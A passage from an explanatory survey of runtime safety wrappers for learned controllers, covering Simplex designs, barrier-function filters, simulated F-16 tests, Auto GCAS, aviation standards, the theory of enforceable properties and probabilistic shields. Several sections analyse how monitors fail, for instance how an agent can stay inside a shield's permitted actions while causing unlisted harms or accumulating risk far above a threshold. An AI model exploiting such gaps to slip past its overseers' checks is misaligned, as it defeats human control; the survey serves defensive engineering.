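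The backup set allows a finite simulation to establish safety for all time. Designers can shorten the simulation by using a larger backup set, which takes less time to reach. Simulation is also easier to adapt to changes such as a heavier vehicle load, because engineers can update a parameter instead of recomputing the whole safe set. But predictions become less accurate the further ahead they reach. A simulation also checks the state only at separate moments, so it can miss a brief violation between checks unless the designer adds a buffer.

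In *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021) tested both options on a simulated spacecraft approaching another from almost 10 kilometres away. The main controller was aggressive and ignored the speed limits, one of which became stricter as the spacecraft got closer. The researchers combined each way of judging safety with two ways of intervening: switching to a backup command or adjusting the original command as little as possible. All four wrappers kept the spacecraft within its limits. The table shows their average computing times over 100 simulations, relative to the fastest.

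| How the wrapper judges safety | Switches to a backup command | Adjusts the command |
|---|---|---|
| Precomputed safe set | 1 | 3.25 |
| Simulated recovery | 11.31 | 13.33 |

The simulated recoveries covered only five seconds, and longer ones would take more computation. The wrapper that combined simulation with switching also chattered, meaning it switched rapidly back and forth between controllers. Dunlap and colleagues recommend a precomputed safe set whenever engineers can find one, but acknowledge that finding one becomes harder as the dynamics and safety rules grow more complicated.

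### Adjusting the command instead of replacing it

Switching between controllers is abrupt, as in the braking example, where the car goes from full acceleration to full braking in a single step. A safety filter based on a control barrier function intervenes more gradually. The barrier function is a margin like *h*, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter limits how fast the system can use up this margin, and the limit tightens as the margin shrinks.

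These filters usually assume that the state *x* changes at the rate *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, where *f* describes how the system moves by itself and *g* describes the effect of the command *u*. If the main controller requests the command *u*ᵣ, the filter solves this problem at every control step:

minimise ‖*u* − *u*ᵣ‖² over all commands *u* that the actuators can carry out,

subject to ∇*h*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*) + α(*h*(*x*)) ≥ 0.

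The first line picks the command closest to the requested one. In the second, the first term is the rate at which the margin changes under the command *u*, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The constraint keeps the margin from falling faster than α(*h*). At the edge of the safe set *h* is zero, so the margin cannot fall and the system cannot leave. Since the constraint is linear in the command, the problem is a quadratic programme, which standard solvers handle quickly.

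For the car, the constraint becomes −2*x*₂(1 + *u*) + α(*h*) ≥ 0. If α(*h*) is simply *h* and the car is moving at 1 metre per second, the filter limits its acceleration as follows:

- At 2 metres from the wall, *h* is 3 and the acceleration can be at most 0.5.
- At 1 metre, *h* is 1 and the car must brake at half strength or harder.
- At half a metre, *h* is 0 and the car must brake fully.

The switching rule would still allow full acceleration at 1 metre. The filter therefore intervenes earlier in exchange for a smoother ride. The choice of α controls this trade-off. With α(*h*) = 5*h*, the filter would also allow full acceleration at 1 metre, but it would then have to brake more sharply.

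The guarantee holds only if the problem always has a solution. For the car it does, because full braking makes the first term zero and α(*h*) is never negative inside the safe set. Other barrier functions can fail, such as the distance to the wall, −*x*₁. It changes at the rate −*x*₂, which does not depend on the current acceleration, so if the constraint is not already satisfied, no choice of *u* can satisfy it. Finding a suitable *h* is as difficult as finding a safe set in advance, since the states where *h* is at least zero must form a safe set. A filter can instead derive its constraints from simulated recoveries, as in the lower right entry of the table, but it then needs a baseline controller again.

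Filters handle several rules at once better than switching designs do, because each rule can add its own constraint to the same problem. A switching design has to rank the rules or find a backup manoeuvre that satisfies them all. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted zone. One experimental system deals with the most critical threat first, as a human pilot would, and may leave the zone while avoiding the ground. An integrated design could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs much more to develop.

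Dunlap and colleagues recommend filters for physical tests and operational use when the onboard computer is fast enough, and switching when it is not. Having people on board is another reason to prefer switching because, according to Hobbs and colleagues, people place more trust in a simple manoeuvre that matches their training.

### Black-Box Simplex: when the baseline controller is unverified too

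Verifying a baseline controller can be difficult, and engineers have no direct method for constructing a verified one when the system's dynamics are nonlinear. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) remove the need to verify the baseline controller by having it propose complete plans, which the decision module checks before use.

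A plan is a finite sequence of commands, the last of which repeats forever once the others are finished. A plan is permanently safe from a given state if following it keeps the system within its rules forever, whatever disturbances the model allows. The decision module always stores one such plan. Each control step then proceeds as follows:

1. The advanced controller proposes a single command.
2. The baseline controller proposes a plan that begins with this command and continues with a recovery.
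3. The decision module checks the proposed plan. If it can show that the plan is permanently safe, the new plan replaces the stored one. Otherwise it keeps the stored plan.
4. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan, and the rest of the plan remains in storage.

The first theorem guarantees that the system never breaks a rule, whatever either controller outputs. It assumes that the first stored plan is permanently safe and that the decision module is correct, meaning it accepts only permanently safe plans.

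The proof is by induction. Suppose the stored plan is permanently safe at the start of a step. The module either keeps that plan or replaces it with another, which is also permanently safe because the module is correct. In both cases, the plan's first command is safe to carry out, and the rest of the plan is permanently safe from the resulting state. The stored plan is therefore permanently safe at the start of the next step, and the same argument applies to every later step.

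The theorem also covers controllers that crash or respond too late. If the baseline controller produces no plan in time, or the check takes too long, the system follows the plan it already has. Mehmood and colleagues suggest running the untrusted controllers on separate hardware so that their failures cannot disable the decision module.

Safety alone is easy to achieve, since a decision module that rejected every new plan would satisfy the theorem. The car would simply carry out its first plan and stay parked. The second theorem therefore concerns transparency, meaning that the advanced controller keeps control throughout. It has three conditions:

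- Every command from the advanced controller is recoverable, so that a permanently safe plan exists from the state that follows.
- The baseline controller finds a permanently safe plan beginning with that command whenever one exists.
- The decision module accepts every permanently safe plan, as well as rejecting all others.

At each step, the advanced controller's command is recoverable, so some permanently safe plan begins with it. The baseline controller therefore finds such a plan, and the decision module accepts it. The system then carries out the plan's first command, which is the advanced controller's own.

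With disturbances, the first part of this proof requires "recoverable" to mean that one fixed plan works for every state the disturbance might produce. Having a different plan for each state would not be enough, because the stored plan cannot react to what happens. This also makes Black-Box Simplex more cautious when the model is uncertain. In an experiment with seven simulated robots, the range of positions each robot might reach grew with every step of the plan, because the plan did not correct for errors.

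Safety depends on the decision module, the initial plan and the model used for checking, so poor controllers cannot make the system unsafe. They can, however, make it useless by constantly forcing it back onto stored plans. A developer can therefore use a neural network as the baseline controller and treat its mistakes as a performance problem.

### Fifteen simulated F-16s

Mehmood and colleagues tested the idea on groups of simulated F-16s, each described by 16 variables. The aircraft start evenly spaced around a circle and fly towards its centre at 807 feet per second. The advanced controller directs each one straight to the opposite side, which would make them all collide in the middle.

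The baseline controller uses neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original system stored its advice in a table of several hundred gigabytes, which engineers thinned out and compressed into networks. There was good reason not to trust these networks here, since the compression loses information, most testing had involved only two aircraft, and the networks' advice assumes that an aircraft turns immediately, whereas an F-16 has to roll first.

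A single decision module checks a joint plan for all the aircraft by simulating it. The plan must keep every aircraft within its flight limits and at least 1,500 feet from every other aircraft. By the end, the aircraft must be flying nearly level and moving away from each other, so they can safely continue straight. The first stored plan has each aircraft circle clockwise forever.

The researchers compared Black-Box Simplex with the networks acting alone:

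- With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass 175 feet apart. A distance below 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision. Under Black-Box Simplex, the smallest separation was 1,602 feet.
- With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the networks alone kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart and pushed them far off course. Black-Box Simplex let them come within 1,600 feet of each other, and their paths stayed much closer to straight lines.
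- With 15 aircraft, two collided when the networks acted alone. Under Black-Box Simplex, all 15 crossed the circle with a smallest separation of 1,500.5 feet. They formed something like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

The half-foot margin shows how little space the method wastes, but it is meaningful only in a simulation with an exact model. In real flight, errors in measured position would be much larger than half a foot, and the decision module would have to allow for them. Mehmood and colleagues tried this on the seven robots by calculating every position the robots might reach given errors in measurement or motion, which took about two milliseconds on a laptop. But the robots' dynamics are linear, and such calculations are much harder for an F-16's nonlinear dynamics.

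Computing time is another obstacle. On the same laptop, the flight simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. One processor handling all 15 in turn could simulate only about 7 seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions, but crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. If the checks ran out of time, the safety theorem would still hold, but the aircraft would keep following their stored plan and might never get across. Faster code and parallel processors would close much of this gap.

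### Auto GCAS and the record from real aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in service on American F-16s since 2014, is a Simplex design in which the pilot fills the role of the advanced controller. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. When the path comes within a buffer distance of the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It keeps control until the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

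It addresses crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), an article from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

Hobbs and colleagues report that the developers ranked their requirements in an unexpected order: the system must first do no harm, then avoid interfering with the pilot, and only then prevent collisions. To do no harm, it must not act during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. A failed navigation unit, for example, might make the system roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. To avoid interfering with the pilot, it must not act during landing, and the pilot must be able to switch it off.

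These exceptions mean that an F-16 can still hit the ground while Auto GCAS is working as intended. The developers accepted this partly because the wrapper can't protect a pilot who has turned it off, and one pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn it off. The order of priorities was critical to pilots' acceptance of the system.

To keep false activations rare, the developers needed to know how late a recovery could begin. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and dive angles, and began an aggressive recovery when they felt they had to. The researchers measured how long each recovery began before the last moment when it could still clear the ground. From the results, they set a limit of 1.5 seconds. An automatic recovery that begins with less than 1.5 seconds left does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot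 would already have acted.

The May 2016 rescue over Arizona shows why the system has to take control and not just warn the pilot. A recorded voice in the cockpit called "altitude" and then "pull up", and the student's instructor ordered him over the radio three times to recover, but the student was unconscious and could not respond. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a page by one of the system's developers, the student came round during the automatic manoeuvre and pulled up harder himself.

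The system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to the latest published count. Tal Galaor, who heads Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, gave these figures when announcing that Israel would install the system on its own F-16s (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2 December 2026). The count may be out of date, since Lockheed Martin's page gives the same numbers alongside plans for 2019 and 2020. The US Navy will also begin installing the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

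This is strong evidence that a simple, trusted manoeuvre can rescue an aircraft from an untrusted controller. It is weaker evidence about learned controllers, because pilots rarely choose to fly to the edge of the safe set. A network trained to maximise performance might fly there on every flight if the fastest route lies along the edge. Its wrapper would then intervene far more often, and small errors in the model would matter more.

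Engineers have nevertheless proposed the same arrangement for learned components. In Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), monitors check for unsafe or unexpected behaviour and switch to a safe alternative, so that the network's unpredictability does not affect the aircraft's safety. Zheng and colleagues' 2026 proposal for vehicles and robots that contain foundation models (large general-purpose networks) also includes a Simplex layer. The monitor's thresholds in their design come partly from testing, so its reliability would depend on how well the tests cover real conditions.

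### What aviation standards accept

The most directly relevant standard is ASTM F3269. The first version, from 2017, covered unmanned aircraft. The current one, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), applies to aircraft systems in general. It offers run-time assurance, the aviation industry's term for wrappers of this kind, as an alternative to assuring a complex function at design time. The wrapped function can even be an off-the-shelf product not developed to aerospace standards.

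ASTM F3269 does not exempt the wrapper, whose components must meet whatever level of assurance the aircraft's safety assessment calls for. If a failure could destroy the aircraft, the monitor and the backup controller must satisfy the strictest requirements. This matches Sha's argument for concentrating certification effort on the simple part of the system. Hobbs and colleagues add that the 2021 revision allows filters as well as switching designs. F3269 is a voluntary industry standard, and following it is not enough by itself to get an aircraft approved to fly.

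Regulators have been slower to settle on rules for machine learning itself. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) reviews the guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration, and describes it as a set of concept papers and roadmaps. The industry bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint process standard for AI on board aircraft, which *GURU* listed as in development in November 2026.

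The paper reads all of these documents as placing the learned component behind an independently designed monitor with hard limits, under human supervision. Its claim that official guidance "now requires this pattern" is too strong, because concept papers and an unfinished standard cannot require anything yet. The company behind the paper is also developing a product based on the same pattern. The documents are better evidence of where regulators are heading than of what they will certify today.

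## Which kinds of behaviour can a runtime wrapper enforce at all?

Some requirements are impossible for any wrapper to enforce, however rigorously it is built. The theory of which requirements a wrapper can enforce comes mostly from computer security, where the unverified component is a program and the wrapper is a monitor between the program and the rest of the machine.

### Monitors that can only halt a program

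*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gave the first exact answer. Its monitor checks each step a program is about to take, and either allows the step or permanently halts the program. The monitor has access only to the current run so far, so its decisions cannot depend on what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

This limits what the monitor can enforce in three ways:

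- The requirement must judge each trace by itself, without comparing it with others.
- Once a trace has broken the requirement, no continuation may repair it. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot let a violation through in the hope of a later repair.
- A trace that breaks the requirement must do so after finitely many steps. Otherwise there is never a step at which to halt.

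Together these conditions define a safety property, so a halting monitor can enforce only safety properties. For example, it can enforce "the program sends no message after it has read a file" by recording whether the program has read a file. It cannot enforce "a customer who pays eventually receives the service". It can block any action other than providing the service once the customer has paid, but the seller can still do nothing, so the customer may never receive the service.

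A runtime wrapper also cannot enforce some safety properties, such as a rule that no user may wait more than ten seconds for a shared resource. Halting the program does not stop the clock, so the ten seconds still run out. In Ramadge and Wonham's terms, the passage of time is an uncontrollable event. Halting works if the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds.

### Monitors that can edit

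*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) defines monitors that can drop a program's steps or insert new ones, as well as halt the program. A monitor must be sound, meaning that its output always meets the requirement, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the effect of any trace that already meets the requirement. Transparency is needed because a monitor that blocked everything would otherwise count as a success.

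Transparency allows harmless changes. For instance, closing a file twice may have the same effect as closing it once. For each monitor, the table gives one requirement it can enforce and one it cannot.

| Monitor | What it can do | Can enforce | Cannot enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Allow a step or halt the program | No message after reading a file | The login rule |
| Suppression | Allow a step, drop it or halt | The login rule | The ticket rule |
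| Insertion | Allow a step, insert others or halt | The ticket rule | The login rule |
| Edit | Insert and drop steps freely | A program that does anything eventually runs an audit | Every resource that the program opens, it eventually closes (with two or more resources) |

The login rule requires users to log in with authentication. An unauthenticated login followed by an authenticated one has the same effect as the authenticated login alone. If a user first tries to log in without authentication, a truncation monitor can neither allow the attempt, because an authenticated login may never follow, nor halt, because one may come next. A suppression monitor drops the unauthenticated login and waits. An insertion monitor could add an authenticated login, but if the user then made one too, there would be two authenticated logins, which is not equivalent to one.

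The ticket rule comes from San Francisco's cable cars. A passenger may board only once and must show a ticket before or after boarding, and showing it twice is allowed. When someone boards without having shown a ticket, an insertion monitor adds the step "show ticket to driver". A suppression monitor cannot enforce this rule, because it must allow or drop the boarding before it is clear whether the passenger will show a ticket afterwards.

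An edit monitor can enforce more rules because it can hold steps back. It lets the program continue as if each step had happened, then releases the held steps together once they form a valid trace, much as a database commits a transaction. To enforce the audit rule, it releases nothing until the program runs the audit. If the program never runs the audit, no steps are released, so this works only if the rule allows an empty trace.

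*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) extends the theory to programs that may run forever. It proves that edit monitors can enforce every "renewal" property, provided that the empty trace is valid and a program can check whether any finite trace is valid. In a renewal property, an infinite trace is valid exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes are valid, so on a valid infinite trace the monitor keeps reaching points where it can release the actions it is holding. All safety properties are renewal properties, and so are some liveness properties, such as the audit rule.

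A monitor that holds back actions until it can safely release them as a batch cannot enforce the rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens. A program might open A, open B, close A, open A again, close B, open B again, and so on forever. It closes everything it opens, but something is open at every moment after the start, so the monitor never reaches a point at which it could safely release the batch.

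Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier (2011), in *What can you Verify and Enforce at Runtime?*, reach a similar boundary without assuming any particular monitor. They define a property as enforceable if every invalid infinite trace has a longest valid prefix, which the monitor should output. "From some point on, the program does only *a*" is not enforceable under this definition. The trace *a, b, a, b, …* is invalid, but every prefix that ends in *a* is valid, so the trace has no longest valid prefix.

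A runtime monitor can sometimes enforce a property even when it's impossible to detect a violation. One example is the rule that an acknowledgement eventually follows every request. An observer can never reach a final verdict on this rule, because any finite trace could still be extended to satisfy or violate it. An edit monitor can enforce the rule by holding back each request until the program produces the acknowledgement.

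### When a step cannot wait

That last solution fails if the acknowledgement comes from another machine, which cannot answer a request it never received. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker acknowledge this limit. A monitor cannot pretend to send an email and wait for the reply before deciding whether to actually send it. It also cannot hold back an action whose effect depends on timing, such as a steering command, because the car will have moved by the time the monitor releases the command.

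Ligatti and colleagues had already studied monitors that must pass on each step of a valid trace before looking at the next. If the program can take any steps in any order, such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, even if it can insert and drop steps. Suppose some stretch of a trace breaks the requirement but a later step could repair it. The monitor cannot both pass the stretch unaltered in case the repair comes and alter it in case the repair does not come.

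Shields and Simplex designs have to decide on each command as it arrives, so this result applies to them. Even though they can replace a command, they can enforce only safety properties unless they give up transparency.

Knowledge about the program can widen the range of behaviour a wrapper can enforce. If engineers have inserted code that closes every open resource before the program exits, a halting monitor can let the program open resources and rely on that code to close them. A wrapper around a learned component usually can't rely on such knowledge, because the wrapper's proof assumes nothing about the component.

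### Acting in a world that moves by itself

The security theory also assumes that stopping is harmless, because a halted program breaks no further rules. But a wrapper cannot halt the environment, as Könighofer and colleagues point out. An aircraft that receives no more commands keeps flying and eventually crashes. The wrapper therefore needs a nonempty safe set, and whether one exists depends on the environment as well as the requirement.

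A safety property that is enforceable in theory can be impossible to enforce on a particular system. Suppose the hot-water tank's valve had to keep each setting for a minute instead of three seconds. Opening it could then add 2 × 60 = 120 litres, more than the tank holds, so opening it would never be safe. Leaving it closed could drain the tank, and leaving it open could make the tank overflow. The safe set is therefore empty, and no shield exists. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests lowering the safety requirements in such cases, if possible.

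The same tank shows that shields, unlike halting monitors, cannot always be combined by running them side by side. Schneider observes that several halting monitors running together enforce all of their requirements, since any one of them can halt the program. With the one-minute valve, a shield against overflowing could keep the valve closed forever, and a shield against running dry could keep it open forever, but no shield can prevent both. Designers therefore have to compute one shield for all the requirements together, or prove that the separate shields never block every action between them.

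### Liveness: when should the wrapper step in?

Suppose a delivery drone must eventually reach its destination, and the agent has been flying it in circles for an hour. The wrapper could take over, but however long the agent has circled, it might still be about to head for the destination by itself. If the wrapper always waits, the drone may never arrive. A wrapper that took over at take-off would get the drone there, but the agent would then have no use.

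A weaker shield only keeps the goal within reach, for example by preventing the agent from draining the battery too far from the destination. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that this can be enough if the agent is ε-greedy (it usually takes the action it rates highest but sometimes picks one at random), because such an agent eventually tries every action the shield allows. This suits training better than operation, since a trained agent that no longer explores could keep circling, going back to charge whenever the shield forces it to, and never reach the destination.

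A 30-minute limit turns arrival into a safety property, which a shield can enforce by including a clock in its model. Suppose the drone can always get at least one cell closer per minute, whatever the wind does. The shield leaves the agent alone until the number of minutes left equals the number of cells left, and from then on allows only moves towards the destination. A halting monitor could not enforce this deadline because it cannot direct the drone to the destination.

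Enforcing a deadline requires a larger model. A clock that counts 30 minutes multiplies the number of positions by about 30, and the shield also needs information about the destination, which a shield against collisions can leave out. The deadline must also be achievable from the start. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* cites a Simplex design by Maderbacher and colleagues (2023) for such time-bounded requirements.

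When there is no natural deadline, designers can assign a penalty to intervening. The article describes an approach by Avni and colleagues (2019) that assigns penalties to both violations and the shield's interventions. Suppose each minute of delay adds 1 penalty point, and taking over adds 10 points and ends the delay at once. A wrapper that waits ten minutes before taking over never accumulates more than twice the points it would have with perfect foresight. Such penalties determine when the wrapper should step in, but the result depends on how well the designer chose them.

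### Requirements that compare runs

Some requirements concern more than one run. Suppose a program handles a secret bit and publishes another bit. Nobody can tell from a single run whether the published bit gives away the secret, because that depends on what the program would have published if the secret had been different.

In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) define a hyperproperty as a requirement on a whole set of traces, whereas an ordinary property can be judged on each trace separately. Their examples include secure information flow and service level agreements, such as a promise about the average response time over all runs. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, adds robustness, which matters for learned components. Checking whether a small change in an image would have changed a network's answer requires comparing two runs.

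Blocking actions can even cause a leak. Suppose the secret bit and the published bit are independent, so all four combinations occur. A wrapper that blocks every run in which the two bits differ leaves only the runs in which they match, so the published bit now reveals the secret. By contrast, removing runs never causes a violation of a safety property.

Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent leaks actually enforce a stricter safety property. For example, the rule "no message after reading a file" stops the program from sending the file's contents, but also blocks every harmless message after the read. For a more exact check, Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *Monitoring Hyperproperties*, study how to monitor requirements in HyperLTL, a version of linear temporal logic whose formulas can refer to several traces at once.

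A runtime wrapper can enforce some forms of group fairness but not others. Suppose a learned model decides on loans for 100 applicants, 50 from group A and 50 from group B, and the final acceptance rates must be within ten percentage points of each other. The numbers accepted may then differ by at most five. This requirement applies to one finite trace of decisions, so it is a safety property, and a fairness shield can enforce it by counting.

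For example, the model might have decided on 40 applicants from each group, accepting 32 from A and 17 from B. The gap is 15, and ten applicants from each group remain. The shield can still meet the rule, but only by accepting everyone left from B and rejecting everyone left from A, whatever their merits. A shield that interferes as little as possible may therefore treat the last applicants very differently from the first. The calculation also requires the number of applicants still to come from each group.

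Even then, the shield guarantees only the totals. Counting actual decisions cannot show whether an applicant would have received the same answer had they belonged to the other group, because that depends on a run that never happened. A limit on the probability of a crash also concerns the whole set of possible runs, which is a problem for shields that tolerate some risk.

### Freedom inside the safe set

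Designers write a shield's specification without reference to the agent's goal, so the same shield can serve any agent. The shield does not constrain how the agent chooses among the actions it permits. An agent could waste as much heating energy as the tank's shield allows and still satisfy the specification. Similarly, a drone whose shield keeps it from hitting buildings could still deliver a parcel to the wrong address or film people's gardens on the way.

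A maximally permissive shield leaves every safe policy unchanged, including useless and malicious ones, so greater permissiveness does not help here. Könighofer and colleagues observe that formal methods usually treat the AI system as a black box that might act adversarially. The proof therefore holds even for an adversarial agent, but it covers only the harms listed in the specification.

Engineers can extend the list of behaviours a wrapper enforces. They can keep the drone away from gardens by specifying a set of forbidden cells, and prevent deliveries to the wrong address by including the address in the model. But nobody can specify a set of forbidden states for "bring the customer what she meant to order", and much of what people ask of language-model agents is like this.

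## Why can a permissive shield let through more risk than its threshold?

A limit on the probability of a crash covers all the runs a system might have, weighted by their likelihood, but a shield has access only to the run in progress. Shields that tolerate some risk therefore usually check the risk of the next action instead, and these risks can add up over a run to a total far above the intended limit.

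### When zero risk is out of reach

The water tank's shield tolerates no risk. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains why this is often impractical. Sensors and actuators, for example, rarely fail, but a failure can be catastrophic. Assuming in the model that they never fail is too optimistic, but assuming they might fail at any moment is too pessimistic to be useful. A drone also cannot rule out hitting another aircraft that flies erratically.

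In such cases, engineers assign probabilities to the failures and accept a small chance of harm. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) suggest limiting an autonomous taxi's probability of collision to 0.5 per cent.

The limit usually has to cover a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. If a motor has a one-in-a-million chance of failing each minute, a drone that flew forever would be certain to lose it eventually, so no limit below 100 per cent could be met. The horizon can be the length of the mission, the life of the battery or the time a safety procedure takes. Jansen and colleagues add that errors in an approximate model build up over longer horizons.

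### How the shield scores an action

A probabilistic shield gives each action a score, which is the lowest achievable probability of harm after that action. Let *m*ₕ(*s*) be the lowest achievable probability of harm within *h* steps from state *s*. It is 1 in an unsafe state, and with no steps left it is 0 in any other state. The score of action *a* is the average of this quantity over the possible next states:

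*r*ₕ(*s*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *m*ₕ₋₁(*s*′), and *m*ₕ(*s*) is the smallest *r*ₕ(*s*, *a*) over all actions *a*.

For example, a drone flying north might have a 5 per cent chance of being blown into a building. Otherwise it reaches a cell from which even the safest route has a 2 per cent risk. Flying north then has a risk of 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.069, or 6.9 per cent. If every other action is riskier, 6.9 per cent is the lowest risk for the drone's current cell, and the algorithm uses it to score actions that lead there. The computing time grows in proportion to the number of states, actions and steps.

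The simplest rule is to block every action that scores above a fixed threshold. But in some states every action is risky, and this rule would block them all. The δ-shield of Jansen and colleagues avoids this by comparing each action with the safest one available. It allows action *a* if

δ · *r*(*s*, *a*) ≤ *m*(*s*),

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 1, only the safest actions remain. With δ = 0.5, the agent may take up to twice the lowest possible risk, and with δ = 0 it may do anything. At least one action is always available.

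Jansen and colleagues tested this shield, set to look ten steps ahead, on the arcade game *Pac-Man*, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. Over 300 training games in the smallest maze, with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won from 4 to 84 per cent. With two ghosts, in a larger maze, the share rose from 4 to 40 per cent. With three it rose only from 1 to 7 per cent, and with four the agent never won, with or without the shield. Several ghosts could encircle the player, and by the time the danger came within ten steps it was too late to escape.

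A short horizon can therefore let risk past a shield. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) compute the scores while the system is running, which makes a short horizon attractive. They warn that the agent may still reach a state where every action is dangerous, and recommend a horizon longer than the gap between any two consecutive decisions.

### How acceptable risks add up

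Even with a long horizon, the shield scores each action as if the agent will behave as safely as possible from the next step on, but nothing makes the agent do so. At the next step, the shield scores the actions again, and the agent can take another acceptable risk.

Consider an action that has a 1 per cent chance of causing a crash and, if it doesn't, leaves the agent in a state from which it could avoid all further risk. The action scores 1 per cent, so a shield with a threshold of 1 per cent allows it. If the agent takes such an action at each of 100 steps, and the chances are independent, the probability of a crash is

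1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

Every action met the threshold, but the total risk is 63 per cent.

A thought experiment in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows the choice this forces on designers. An agent can take action A or action B at each step, and the probability of harm within four steps must not exceed 10 per cent. A policy meets this limit if it uses B at most once. The agent has survived its first step and now proposes B. The shield could follow one of three rules:

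1. Allow B, because the agent can still meet the limit from here by choosing A from now on.
2. Allow B only if the agent did not use it at the first step.
3. Never allow B.

The article adopts the first rule and acknowledges its drawback, that the shield will allow B at every step. If each use of B carries a 10 per cent risk of harm, the probability of harm over four uses is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent. The third rule works here, but in other models it can block every action even though safe policies exist.

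The article objects to the second rule because it counts past risks against the agent even when they caused no harm. The rule treats an agent that used B and survived differently from one that used A, though both are now in the same state. Whether that makes sense depends on what the limit is for. If it applies to the share of all missions that end in a crash, the first use of B has to count, because some missions crashed at that point.

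Jansen and colleagues acknowledged that a sequence of bad choices could violate the safety requirement with high probability. They described a stricter shield that scores actions on the assumption that the agent will later make the worst possible choices, but that shield may be too restrictive or leave the agent with no action to take.

Researchers still use shields that judge each step separately. The one in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) may let the agent reach a state where no action meets the threshold. In such a state, it allows only actions whose risk is close to the lowest available.

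### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that even a shield with unlimited memory cannot perfectly solve this problem by remembering past risks and blocking an action only when the total would exceed the limit.

In their framework, a policy is safe if its probability of ever reaching a bad state, measured from the start, is at most a threshold ν. A shield receives the history of the run and the agent's proposed choice, and returns either that choice or another. A choice can be a set of probabilities, such as an even chance of going left or right. The framework defines two ideals:

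- **Strong safety:** whatever policy the agent follows, the shield turns it into a safe policy.
- **Strong permissiveness:** the shield never changes a policy that is already safe.

When the threshold ν is 0, the shields of Alshiekh and colleagues achieve both. Heck and colleagues prove that for every threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state model in which no shield achieves both.

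Their example uses a threshold of 0.5. From the start, chance sends the system to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. In each of these states, the agent can take a safe action, which leads to a good final state, or a harmful action, which leads to a bad one. There are four policies that involve no chance:

| In state 1 | In state 2 | Probability of harm | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | Safe action | 0 | Yes |
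| Harmful action | Safe action | 0.5 | Yes |
| Safe action | Harmful action | 0.5 | Yes |
| Harmful action | Harmful action | 1 | No |

Suppose a run reaches state 1 and the agent proposes the harmful action. If the shield blocks it, the shield interferes with the safe policy in the second row, so it is not strongly permissive. If the shield allows it, the shield must block the harmful action in state 2, because otherwise the unsafe policy in the last row would get through unchanged. But then the shield interferes with the safe policy in the third row. The shield therefore cannot meet both ideals.

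The probability of harm depends on the whole tree of possible runs, but the shield observes only one path through it. Whether the shield should allow the harmful action in state 1 depends on what the agent would have done in state 2, which a run through state 1 never reveals.

The example can be adapted to other thresholds. For a threshold of 10 per cent, suppose the first step leads to state 1 with probability 5 per cent, to state 2 with 5 per cent, straight to harm with 5 per cent, and otherwise to safety. The agent can again take the harmful action in one of the two states without exceeding the threshold, but not in both.

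The problem disappears when the threshold is zero, because each branch must then be free of risk and the shield can check it separately. Jansen and colleagues had already noted in 2020 that probabilistic guarantees have no notion of a maximally permissive policy.

The theorem applies to shields that work with any policy and have no information about it beyond its proposals. A shield that could inspect the whole policy could calculate its total risk and let every safe policy through. But that would require analysing the learned component, which the shield was meant to make unnecessary.

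### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

The shield has no information about the branches the run did not take, so its designer has to assume how the agent would behave on them. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, for which the assumed behavior is as safe as possible, and a pessimistic shield, for which it is as unsafe as possible.

The optimistic shield keeps a running total called incurred risk. Let *V*min(*s*) be the lowest achievable probability of harm from state *s*, and *Q*min(*s*, *d*) the lowest achievable probability once the agent has made choice *d* there. The difference is the risk that the choice adds. The shield multiplies each difference by the probability of the run so far and adds up the results:

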